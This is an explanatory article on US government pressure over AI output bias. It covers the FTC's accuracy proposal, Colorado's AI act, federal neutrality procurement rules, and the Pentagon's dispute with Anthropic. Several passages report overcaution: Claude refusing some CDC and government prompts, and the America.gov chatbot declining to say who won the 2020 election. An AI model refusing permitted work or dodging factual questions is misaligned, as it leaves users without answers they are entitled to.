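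The groups are more persuasive about what accuracy means. A system that diagnoses disease from scans can be right or wrong, because doctors can eventually establish who was ill. The right ranking of job applicants is partly a matter of judgement. The groups think accuracy is an incoherent idea for a chatbot as a whole, because most requests have no single correct answer and there is no neutral version of the model to return to.

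Still, a developer can deceive people about its choices even if no choice is neutral. The three groups accept that ordinary deception law may apply when a company says its product does one thing and secretly designs it to do another. If OpenAI secretly told ChatGPT to favour one party, the FTC could point to a deliberate breach of the company's promise not to compromise objectivity through system messages, which Bailey could not do.

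Such a case would depend on OpenAI having made the promise. It would be harder to bring against a developer that publishes no commitments than against one that publishes detailed ones. As an awkward side effect, aggressive FTC enforcement of the theory would probably lead lawyers to advise developers to promise less.

### What Colorado asks of developers

The FTC's chief example of a law that could push companies into deception is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. The original version, passed in 2024, required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A system was high-risk if it played a substantial part in important decisions such as hiring or lending. Algorithmic discrimination included unlawful disparate impact as well as deliberate unequal treatment. A rule has a disparate impact if it looks neutral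 but puts one group at a disadvantage.

*FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (PYMNTS, 2026) quotes the FTC describing the Colorado act's duty of reasonable care as a "broad duty" to avoid any output that could have a disparate impact. That description makes the act sound stricter than it was, because a duty of reasonable care requires sensible precautions and does not make a company responsible for every unequal result. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had already repealed the original act when the FTC singled it out.

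The revised act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF, it covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and public benefits. Developers must give deployers specified documentation, and deployers must notify the people affected. If someone sues under the state's existing discrimination laws, the act determines how to divide the blame between developer and deployer. A developer is responsible only for uses that it intended, documented, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract.

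The FTC objects that this makes AI companies liable for discrimination "caused by their customers' use of their products". That is accurate, but it omits the limits on that liability. A developer that sells a tool for screening job applicants should expect employers to use it for that purpose.

Neither version of the Colorado act has much to do with chatbots' political answers. The FTC worries about a developer that trains a model to correct "historical injustices" when someone asks a factual question. A chatbot that distorts history is not deciding whether anyone gets a job or a mortgage, and the revised act excludes systems not intended for such decisions. If Colorado ordered chatbots to teach a particular version of history, it would face the same First Amendment objections Texas faced when it tried to control Facebook's feed.

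The case for the acts rests on people who are subject to a system they did not choose. A rejected applicant, much like a campaign whose mail lands in spam, usually has no contract with the company that built the screening tool and no way to see how it works. The applicant may not even know that the employer used one. The three groups cite a well-known case in which Amazon discovered that a recruiting tool it was developing was biased against women. An individual applicant would not have had the data to discover this.

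Supporters also deny that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, said this assumption contradicts more than a decade of research on AI systems. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations also asked the FTC to withdraw the statement.

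### A hiring tool under both demands

Suppose a developer sells employers a tool that scores job applicants, and advertises it as a way to find the people who will do the job best. An employer has 500 male and 500 female applicants and shortlists the 300 with the highest scores. The developer trained the tool on past hiring decisions, from which it learned to give higher scores to people with an unbroken work history. This disadvantages people who took time off to raise children, most of whom are women. The shortlist has 200 men and 100 women, and 235 of those 300 people would do the job well.

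The developer worries about discrimination claims in Colorado and removes work history from the scoring. It can't add points to women's scores instead, because federal law bars employers from adjusting test scores by sex. The new version picks 150 men and 150 women, so 50 women have replaced 50 men on the shortlist. The effect on accuracy depends on how those 100 people would have performed.

Past managers may have disliked career breaks for no good reason. If so, 40 of the 50 women might do the job well, compared with 25 of the 50 men they replaced, and the number of good workers on the shortlist would rise from 235 to 250. The developer would have reduced the gap between men and women and improved the product, so the FTC should have no grounds for complaint.

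But perhaps the job depends on recent experience. Then 35 of the men might have done it well and only 25 of the women, and the total falls to 225. The employer has a less accurate tool than the advertisement promised. If the developer keeps work history in the scoring, it risks a discrimination claim, although discrimination law often permits requirements that are necessary for the job. If it removes work history without telling anyone, the FTC may call that deception.

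The developer often won't know which of these situations it is in. Employers learn how well people perform only after hiring them, so they have no record of how the rejected applicants would have done. A tool can match past hiring decisions closely and still be bad at predicting who will do the job well.

The developer can avoid the problem by telling employers clearly what it changed and that accuracy may suffer. Steptoe reads the statement as allowing this if a persistent and prominent notice says that the system puts compliance with state law ahead of expected accuracy. But if the change had improved the shortlist, the notice would be false, and the developer could mislead its customers to satisfy a rule against deception.

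The example also weakens the FTC's assumption about what customers want. An employer that buys a hiring tool wants both to find good staff and to avoid discrimination suits. It might feel more deceived by a tool that ignored discrimination law than by one that accounted for it.

### Can the FTC override a state law?

The FTC says that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5, and that federal law then prevails. Lawyers call this implied pre-emption. It applies if a company cannot obey both laws or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

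The FTC's own disclosure rule undermines the first argument. If a prominent notice prevents deception, the hiring tool's developer can comply with both Colorado's act and Section 5. The FTC would then have to rely on the second argument and show that when Congress banned deceptive business practices, it also meant to stop states from regulating automated decisions about jobs and loans.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF explain that the only case the FTC cited on this point gives it little support. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a Michigan law that required interstate gas pipeline companies to get state approval before issuing long-term securities. Congress had given a federal agency detailed control over those companies' rates and facilities, but it has not given the FTC comparable control over AI.

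The three groups found a closer precedent in the Federal Communications Commission's attempt to police internet providers. In 2005 the agency published a policy statement on open access to the internet, and in 2008 it applied those principles against Comcast for interfering with file-sharing traffic. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010 because the agency had not tied the order to a duty Congress had given it. The FTC can at least point to Section 5, which bans deception, but a court would decide for itself how far that ban extends.

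The groups also noticed that Trump's December order asked for both the FTC's statement and a proposal for legislation to override state AI laws. If a policy statement could override those laws, there would be less need for the legislation.

### Allies on state laws, opponents on speech

Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote one of the more sympathetic comments, *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026). They agree that state AI laws are becoming a problem, citing a count of more than 1,800 pending AI-related measures, most of them in the states. They argue that the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for everyone because developers cannot build 50 versions of a model. This argument is stronger for general chatbots than for hiring tools, whose buyers already deal with different employment laws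 in different states.

But Purnell and Thierer do not want the FTC to decide which outputs are ideologically distorted, and they call that "algorithmic speech-policing". They think Congress should settle how to divide power between the federal government and the states. Their view on speech is close to that of EFF and its partners, who disagree with them about the Colorado law.

The three digital rights groups ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers. A federal agency announces that newspapers claim to report the truth and that readers rely on this claim. It says any paper that puts an undisclosed ideology ahead of accuracy must therefore change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. Few people would regard that as consumer protection. The comparison is imperfect because most readers know that newspapers have editorial views, while some users may think chatbots are neutral.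 But officials could correct that misunderstanding without judging the answers.

The groups suggest that officials could require developers to publish facts that already exist, such as a model's system prompt, which would reveal many of the hidden instructions that worry the FTC. In one 2026 study they cite, 89% of participants supported some disclosure of system prompts. This requirement would not make a developer describe its own values as a departure from accuracy, as the FTC's proposal might. However, publishing the prompt would not reveal a slant that came from training.

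The groups also object that the FTC has already indicated which political side it dislikes. Its examples of improper goals include correcting "historical injustices" and pursuing "so-called 'equity'", both associated with the left. Another administration could use the same authority against a chatbot's answers on climate science or vaccines, and the groups say they would oppose that too.

The groups' best evidence of uneven treatment concerns Grok. In May 2025 it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and that November it told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. If xAI staff secretly steered these answers, the episodes fit the FTC's theory far better than Colorado's law does, especially since xAI markets Grok as truth-seeking. The groups say the FTC never investigated. That supports their suspicion of partisanship,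 although both episodes came before the FTC proposed the theory, and the agency has not yet used it against anyone else.

In another example, they get the order of events wrong. They write that the FTC's 2025 request for complaints about social media censorship "seemed to work", because Meta later loosened its rules on slurs against LGBTQ people. But Meta announced that change in January 2025, and the FTC didn't make its request until February, so the request cannot have caused the change. Meta may have been anticipating pressure from the new administration.

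### A proposal that nobody has to obey

The Federal Register published the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 7 July and still listed it as a proposal at the end of August. The FTC does not appear to have adopted it since. The law firm BCLP (2026) says a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency can give, and it found it curious that the FTC had asked for public comments.

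A proposal can still influence developers. The FTC conceded in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw", and a company that can't tell where the line is has reason to avoid anything that might count as bias. A cautious developer might drop a fairness adjustment from a hiring tool, or make a chatbot blander about race and history, even if the FTC never contacted it.

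There is no public evidence that this has happened. PYMNTS reported that Google declined to comment on the proposal when Reuters asked, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond. OpenAI continued to revise its Model Spec regularly after the proposal, but the timing is weak evidence that the proposal influenced those revisions.

In June 2026 Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the JAWBONE Act to give developers a better way to resist government pressure. It would create a right to sue federal officials who coerce AI providers into adding, altering or removing what their systems generate. As the three digital rights groups describe it, the bill covers only federal officials, so it would not have applied to Bailey's letters.

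## Government purchasing rules on political neutrality

The federal government also buys AI systems, and as a customer, it can ask for a different product without accusing anyone of deception. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two standards, one for truthfulness and one for political neutrality. Developers can still sell anything they like to other customers, but a large customer's requirements can end up in the product that others use.

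### How one buyer can change everyone's product

A developer that receives such a demand can build a separate government version, change the version it sells to everyone, or give up the sale. The choice depends on its profit on federal sales (*F*), the cost of building and maintaining a separate version (*S*), and the profit it would lose elsewhere by changing the public version (*L*). Complying is worthwhile if *F* exceeds the smaller of *S* and *L*, and changing the public version is the cheaper way to comply if *L* is below *S*. With invented figures of $30 million for *F*, $10 million for *S* and $4 million for *L*, the developer would change the public version. A contract ten times as large would not alter that choice, because *F* only determines whether the developer complies.

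Whether a government purchasing rule also affects the public version of an AI system depends on which layer of the system has to change, because a separate system prompt for the government costs far less than separate post-training. Requirements that a prompt or filter can satisfy should therefore mostly affect only the government's version, while requirements about training are more likely to affect the public version too.

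### What the order requires

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order Trump signed on 23 July 2025, sets out two standards called the Unbiased AI Principles. Truth-seeking requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily find them.

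The exception for prompted judgments lets a model write a partisan speech on request. The exception for accessible judgments matters more to developers. Trump told the budget office to let vendors comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specification or evaluations. A developer might therefore satisfy the principle by publishing its political judgments, without changing the model. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish long specifications. The FTC's later proposal on AI accuracy is stricter because it would require a prominent notice to users.

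The ban also covers only what a developer encodes "intentionally." It would not cover a slant that a model picked up from its pretraining data, although the model could still fall short of the general requirement to be neutral.

Trump justified the order with three examples, without naming the companies. One model had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its pictures. Another had refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but had made them for other races. A third had asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The Viking pictures are the best example because they got checkable facts wrong. But two of the three examples concern images, and the order's binding requirements cover only models that generate language.

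Each contract must also require the vendor to pay decommissioning costs if the agency terminates it for noncompliance after giving the vendor a reasonable time to fix the problem. These are presumably the costs of removing the model and moving the work elsewhere. The order set no limit on them, so a small reseller could owe more than it had earned.

### From principles to paperwork

Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget 120 days to tell agencies how to apply the principles. Its director, Russell Vought, issued memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeated both principles but left out the words "such as DEI".

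An agency that wants to buy a language model must now request four things from the vendor:

- the developer's acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, known risks and test scores;
- tutorials or guides for users;
- a way for users to tell the vendor about outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

Agencies may ask for more when they think a particular use, such as a chatbot that serves the public, calls for it. They can request system prompts, the types of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests, including tests with matched prompts on political topics. They can also ask whether the developer modified the model to comply with rules from any government other than the federal one. If an agency asked, the developer of the hiring tool in the earlier example would have to disclose its adjustment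 for Colorado.

Vought also told agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Agencies should also allow for resellers, who may know little about how the developer trained the model.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and create a process for their staff to report outputs that violate the principles. Where practicable, they should also add the new terms to existing contracts, no later than before extending them. The requirements do not cover national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply them there where practicable. They also do not bind agencies that use a model under a free open-source licence, but those agencies should still check whether the model fits the principles. The memorandum expires after two years unless the budget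 office extends it.

None of these documents has to include a measure of political slant. Vought set no passing score, required no standard test and did not list the topics on which a model must be neutral. A vendor whose model leaned heavily to one side could meet the minimum request by handing over an acceptable use policy, a system card, a user guide and an email address. Most large developers already produce such documents for other customers.

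The paperwork matters more once somebody complains. If an employee at a labour agency reports a chatbot's answer about the minimum wage as partisan, for example, the agency decides whether the answer breaks the principles and, if it does, asks the vendor to correct it. If the vendor refuses, the agency can end the contract for default, because Vought told agencies to identify the transparency requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". Without a fixed standard, enforcement depends largely on which complaints officials choose to pursue.

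### Three versions of a contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, tried to turn the principles into standard contract terms. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March and went further than Trump's order in several ways. GSA restored the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion but dropped the exception for judgments that the user had asked for or could find. Read literally, the draft would have stopped a developer from deliberately training its model to write a partisan speech on request.

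GSA also proposed that a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the vendor's discretionary policies. Developers often try to keep a chatbot neutral by having it decline to take sides, so a model that refused to rank presidents might have satisfied the neutrality rule but broken this one.

Companies objected, and GSA published a much revised draft in June. According to the law firm alert *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), the new draft gave vendors written notice and a chance to fix a problem before they could owe decommissioning costs, and no longer required them to disclose trade secrets. But Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* notes that the draft also listed the ways a vendor might introduce ideological content, including training data, fine-tuning and system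 prompts. The government could test models without warning and had to reveal its benchmarks only if it cited bias as grounds for acting against a vendor.

The June draft drew more than 75 comments. A coalition of contractors said that companies reselling or hosting a model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), an article for the government technology site FedScoop. The data company Palantir, which builds on other developers' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

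GSA announced the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October, according to the law firm Covington's blog, *Inside Government Contracts*. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause mostly dropped both the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgments.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
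|---|---|---|---|
| What the vendor must do | Make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles | Ensure that developers build and monitor the model under the principles | Make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
| Ideology | No favouring of "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | No favouring of "ideological dogmas" | No ban, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
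| Decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped, and only after notice and a chance to fix the problem | Capped at 25% of the affected order |
| Suspension | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | At any time |

On a $2 million order, a vendor could owe at most $500,000 for decommissioning. The suspension term, however, changed in the government's favour: an agency can now stop using a model without citing a performance problem. Vendors must also report, within seven days, any material change that materially increases bias in a model's outputs. They must still provide documents about the principles on request, even though the clause no longer lists them.

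Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah", according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*. She thought the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and as a contract term. But she noted that GSA's options are limited while Trump's order stands. The order and Vought's memorandum still tell agencies to require compliance with both principles, so a vendor could presumably face them again in an individual agency's contract.

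Companies' influence on the purchasing rules is easier to document than the rules' effect on AI models. GSA changed several terms that vendors had criticised, and a spokesperson said the revised clause "reflects that engagement". To detect an effect on the models, researchers would have to ask the federal and public versions of a developer's model the same political questions before and after the developer accepted the terms.

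Losing federal business is a realistic threat for a developer. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts that, before GSA released its first draft, the government ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. But that order followed a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use, so it is weak evidence of how strictly agencies enforce neutrality.

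### May a government buy only neutral AI?

The case for the order is that the government, like any customer, can choose what it buys. An agency that wants a model to draft benefit letters has good reason to reject one that adds political remarks, whichever side they favour. Trump wrote that the government should be slow to regulate how privately sold models work but had a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda. Vendors that dislike the terms can sell to other customers, an option they don't have with a regulator.

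Purchasing rules are also more open than private threats. GSA published its drafts and took two rounds of comments, and the final terms apply equally to Google and a small competitor. Andrew Bailey's letters about the ranking of presidents went through no comparable process.

The main objection to the neutrality principle is that nobody can say very precisely what it forbids. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, told Will that the government should test models for bias, but that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". She worried that officials could label content they disliked as ideological and refuse to work with the company behind it.

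The truth-seeking and neutrality principles in Trump's order can conflict. The order's definition of DEI includes the "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex", which a truthful model should avoid anyway. But it also includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. An official who asks why a hiring test rejects more women than men may need an answer that discusses unconscious bias as one possible cause. The answer would be less informative if it left the concept out, and might be wrong if it presented unconscious bias as the established cause. The truth-seeking principle alone handles this case well, because it already requires the model to acknowledge uncertainty.

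Critics can also fairly say that the order reflects one administration's idea of neutrality, since DEI was the only dogma it named. A later president could keep the same principles, replace that example with scepticism about climate change, and ask vendors to remove a different set of answers. GSA's final wording reduces this risk but does not remove it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will that an administration with a political agenda could still interpret "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" broadly and try to force a vendor to comply.

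The risk that these rules will change public models is harder to assess. The final clause calls for reasonable efforts when vendors "design, train, and configure" a model, and training is the most expensive part of making a separate federal version. The R Street Institute's argument that developers cannot afford 50 versions of a model to satisfy state laws applies here too, since they may not want to make even two. But GSA's March draft provided for tests of systems "as deployed and configured for government users", which a vendor might pass with a federal system prompt. Most developers also say they already aim for accuracy, so the final terms probably give them little reason to retrain. A demand to remove particular ideas from the training data would be more likely to change the models everyone uses.

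The customer's argument also has a limit, because it covers only the answers the government pays for. If an agency cancelled a contract because the developer's public chatbot had criticised the president, it would be using its spending to punish speech outside the contract, and the developer could argue that this was the kind of coercion the Supreme Court condemned in *Vullo*.

### When the government's own chatbot changed its answers

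On 29 September 2026, the day after GSA announced its final clause, Trump launched a chatbot on America.gov to help people find federal services and information. It runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Because the government deploys the chatbot, its staff or contractors can presumably add instructions without asking either company to change its model.

On the day the US government launched its new AI chatbot, journalists asked it whether there had been widespread fraud in the 2020 election, which Trump falsely claims to have won. It replied that official assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome". Democratic politicians then publicised the chatbot's answers about the election, and Senator Adam Schiff called one of them "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration". Asked the same question a day after launch, the chatbot replied, "I do not provide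 political commentary or analysis of past elections." Both replies appear in The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP.

Nobody has established why the answers changed. According to Weissert's Associated Press report, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (2026), which Fortune carried, the refusals had already begun while Trump was still speaking at the launch event. The chatbot also declined to say whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies. Fortune blamed the White House in its headline, which goes further than the evidence.

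The next day's answers were inconsistent. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the chatbot refused at about 9:15 that morning to tell one Axios reporter who had won, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had. By the time Axios published the story that afternoon, the first reporter was getting answers again. The chatbot still contradicted Trump on inflation that day, telling AFP that official data did not support his claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

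David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Axios innocent explanations for the site's answers. A question about the 2020 election may be close to what a model treats as too political, so the model answers it on some attempts and refuses on others. Gemini and Grok may also have different thresholds, and the site can reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance could be responsible but said the site's guardrails might also be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants.

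A new instruction could explain when the refusals began, and stored answers could explain why some users kept seeing the old replies for a while. But chance and differences between the two models could also produce a mix of answers and refusals, and journalists asked too few questions to distinguish these explanations. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide "the most accurate and reliable" information. GSA did not immediately answer Axios' questions about the guardrails, and the chatbot would not reveal its instructions.

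If someone did add an instruction, they could have had an ordinary reason. A service that helps people renew passports has little need to discuss elections, and a rule against all political topics would treat both parties alike. But who won an election is a fact, and the chatbot wrongly classed it as "political commentary". If officials had secretly instructed it to avoid facts that embarrassed the president, they would have built in a partisan judgment that users cannot see, which Trump's order forbids vendors to do.

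Some refusals continued into October. On 7 October, *Trump's A.I. chatbot rewrites arts agencies' words* (Schrader, 2026) reported that the chatbot would not say whether Trump had ever been sued over art, on the grounds that the sitting president was "a private individual". Publishing the site's system prompt, with a record of when it changed, would show whether anyone had told the chatbot to avoid such questions. Vought's memorandum lets agencies request system prompts from their vendors but does not require them to publish their own.

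## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

A government customer can also object to a developer's rules on how its system may be used. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic let the military use Claude for anything lawful. Anthropic insisted on excluding two uses, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk. Each side has since won a ruling in a different court.

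### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards with the same ceiling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later set out the undisputed facts of the quarrel in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

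Anthropic had already loosened its usage policy for the military, which could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But the policy had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks its own targets and fires on them.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

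Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A developer is well placed to judge its model's reliability but has no special authority on what surveillance law should permit. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

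### Limits in the contract and limits in the model

Anthropic restricts the commercial version of Claude through training, filters, and a usage policy that customers must accept. On Claude Gov, the version for national security work, the filters only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

Both disputed limits were in Anthropic's usage policy. The company could not read the military's prompts, so it might never have found out if the department had broken its promise. It also could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

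A limit trained into a model applies regardless of what the contract says. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. An "all lawful uses" term in the contract would not have prevented those refusals. The Pentagon would also have to test any retrained model before using it.

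The emails and drafts that Lin describes were about contract language. Anthropic offered to give up most of its contractual limits, but nothing in her order shows that the company changed Claude's training because of the dispute.

### The deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential.

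Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media. He ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

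Several agencies acted within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Michael's four-page risk memo was dated 2 March, the next business day, and Hegseth did not sign the formal designation until 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

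### Why the designation is a stronger lever than a lost contract

Supply-chain-risk powers exist to keep sabotaged technology out of sensitive government systems. Congress gave the Pentagon one such power in 2010 because it worried that a globalised computer industry had left military networks open to attack. The department's 2012 instructions described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Hegseth used this power and a similar one from 2018, which the administrative law blog Notice & Comment calls rarely used.

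A company that loses a contract loses that income, but a designated company also can't supply other firms for the military work the designation covers. A contractor that has built Claude into a product for the Pentagon therefore has to take it out. Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" would also have reached a contractor that used Claude only in its civilian business, but government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised that part.

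Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that full enforcement of the ban would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of the July agreement. Lin noted that the government had not rebutted this estimate.

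In the simplified calculation for purchasing rules, a developer that refused to comply lost only its profit on federal sales. Under a designation, it also loses its profit on sales to customers who work for the Pentagon or who fear that buying Claude will anger the administration. A developer willing to give up a government contract may not be able to afford these further losses.

### Two courts and two statutes

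Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Lin's court in California handled the claims about the 2010 law and the orders from Trump and Hegseth.

On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked all the measures challenged before her. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, she wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. The Congressional Research Service wrote that this undid Lin's injunction, but her order was still in force in August. The Pentagon could therefore exclude Claude while other agencies kept using it, MeriTalk reported.

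The final rulings came a month apart.

| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | Designation under the 2010 law, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban | Exclusion under the 2018 law |
| Retaliation for speech | Yes: Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive | No: the motive was its refusal of a contract term |
| Statutory authority | Exceeded: Anthropic was not an adversary likely to commit sabotage | Within the law, whatever Anthropic's motives |
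| Due process | Violated: no notice or hearing beforehand | Satisfied: prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion |

Lin and the D.C. Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the government had harmed the company, but they disagreed about the government's motive. Judge Gregory Katsas, whose majority opinion appears in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the department had hired it anyway. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026, and it acted only when the talks failed.

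Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the history. The two limits had been in place for two years, during which the department cleared Anthropic for top-secret work and praised Claude. Nobody at the department had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press.

Timing cannot settle whether the government excluded Anthropic for its refusal or its criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both. Michael's memo is more revealing. He wrote that the risk increased when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and that the company had then behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". This makes it hard to accept Katsas's conclusion that the speech had no causal connection to the exclusion. But the memo doesn't show that a company that refused quietly would have avoided exclusion. Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted the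 same way without the criticism, and she found that it had not proved this.

The government normally has more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as a customer than when it regulates the public. Lin held that Trump and Hegseth had gone beyond a customer's role by banning Anthropic across the government and telling private companies not to deal with it. She thought their orders would fail even under the looser standard for contractors.

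The statutes also differ. The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that it concerns covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. The 2018 law covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny its use. Katsas read "manipulate" to mean simply arranging or controlling something with skill, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. Under that reading, a company can be a risk even if it intends no harm.

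Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the 2018 law to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the department considered unreasonable. Her reading seems more natural, because the words next to "manipulate" include "sabotage" and "maliciously", though the list also includes extracting data, which need not be malicious.

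In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas also counted the limits in Claude's training as part of the risk. He wrote that restrictions encoded in Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The dispute began over contract terms, but this reasoning extends to what a developer trains its model to refuse. Other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so a secretary might exclude them on the same grounds. The secretary would still have to find that national security required the exclusion and that no milder measure was reasonably available.

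Katsas and Lin read the same incident differently. Katsas wrote that a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had left the department unsure that Claude would work as needed. Lin wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the operation while talking to a software vendor, but that the company did nothing to stop it and Amodei told the department he had no objection.

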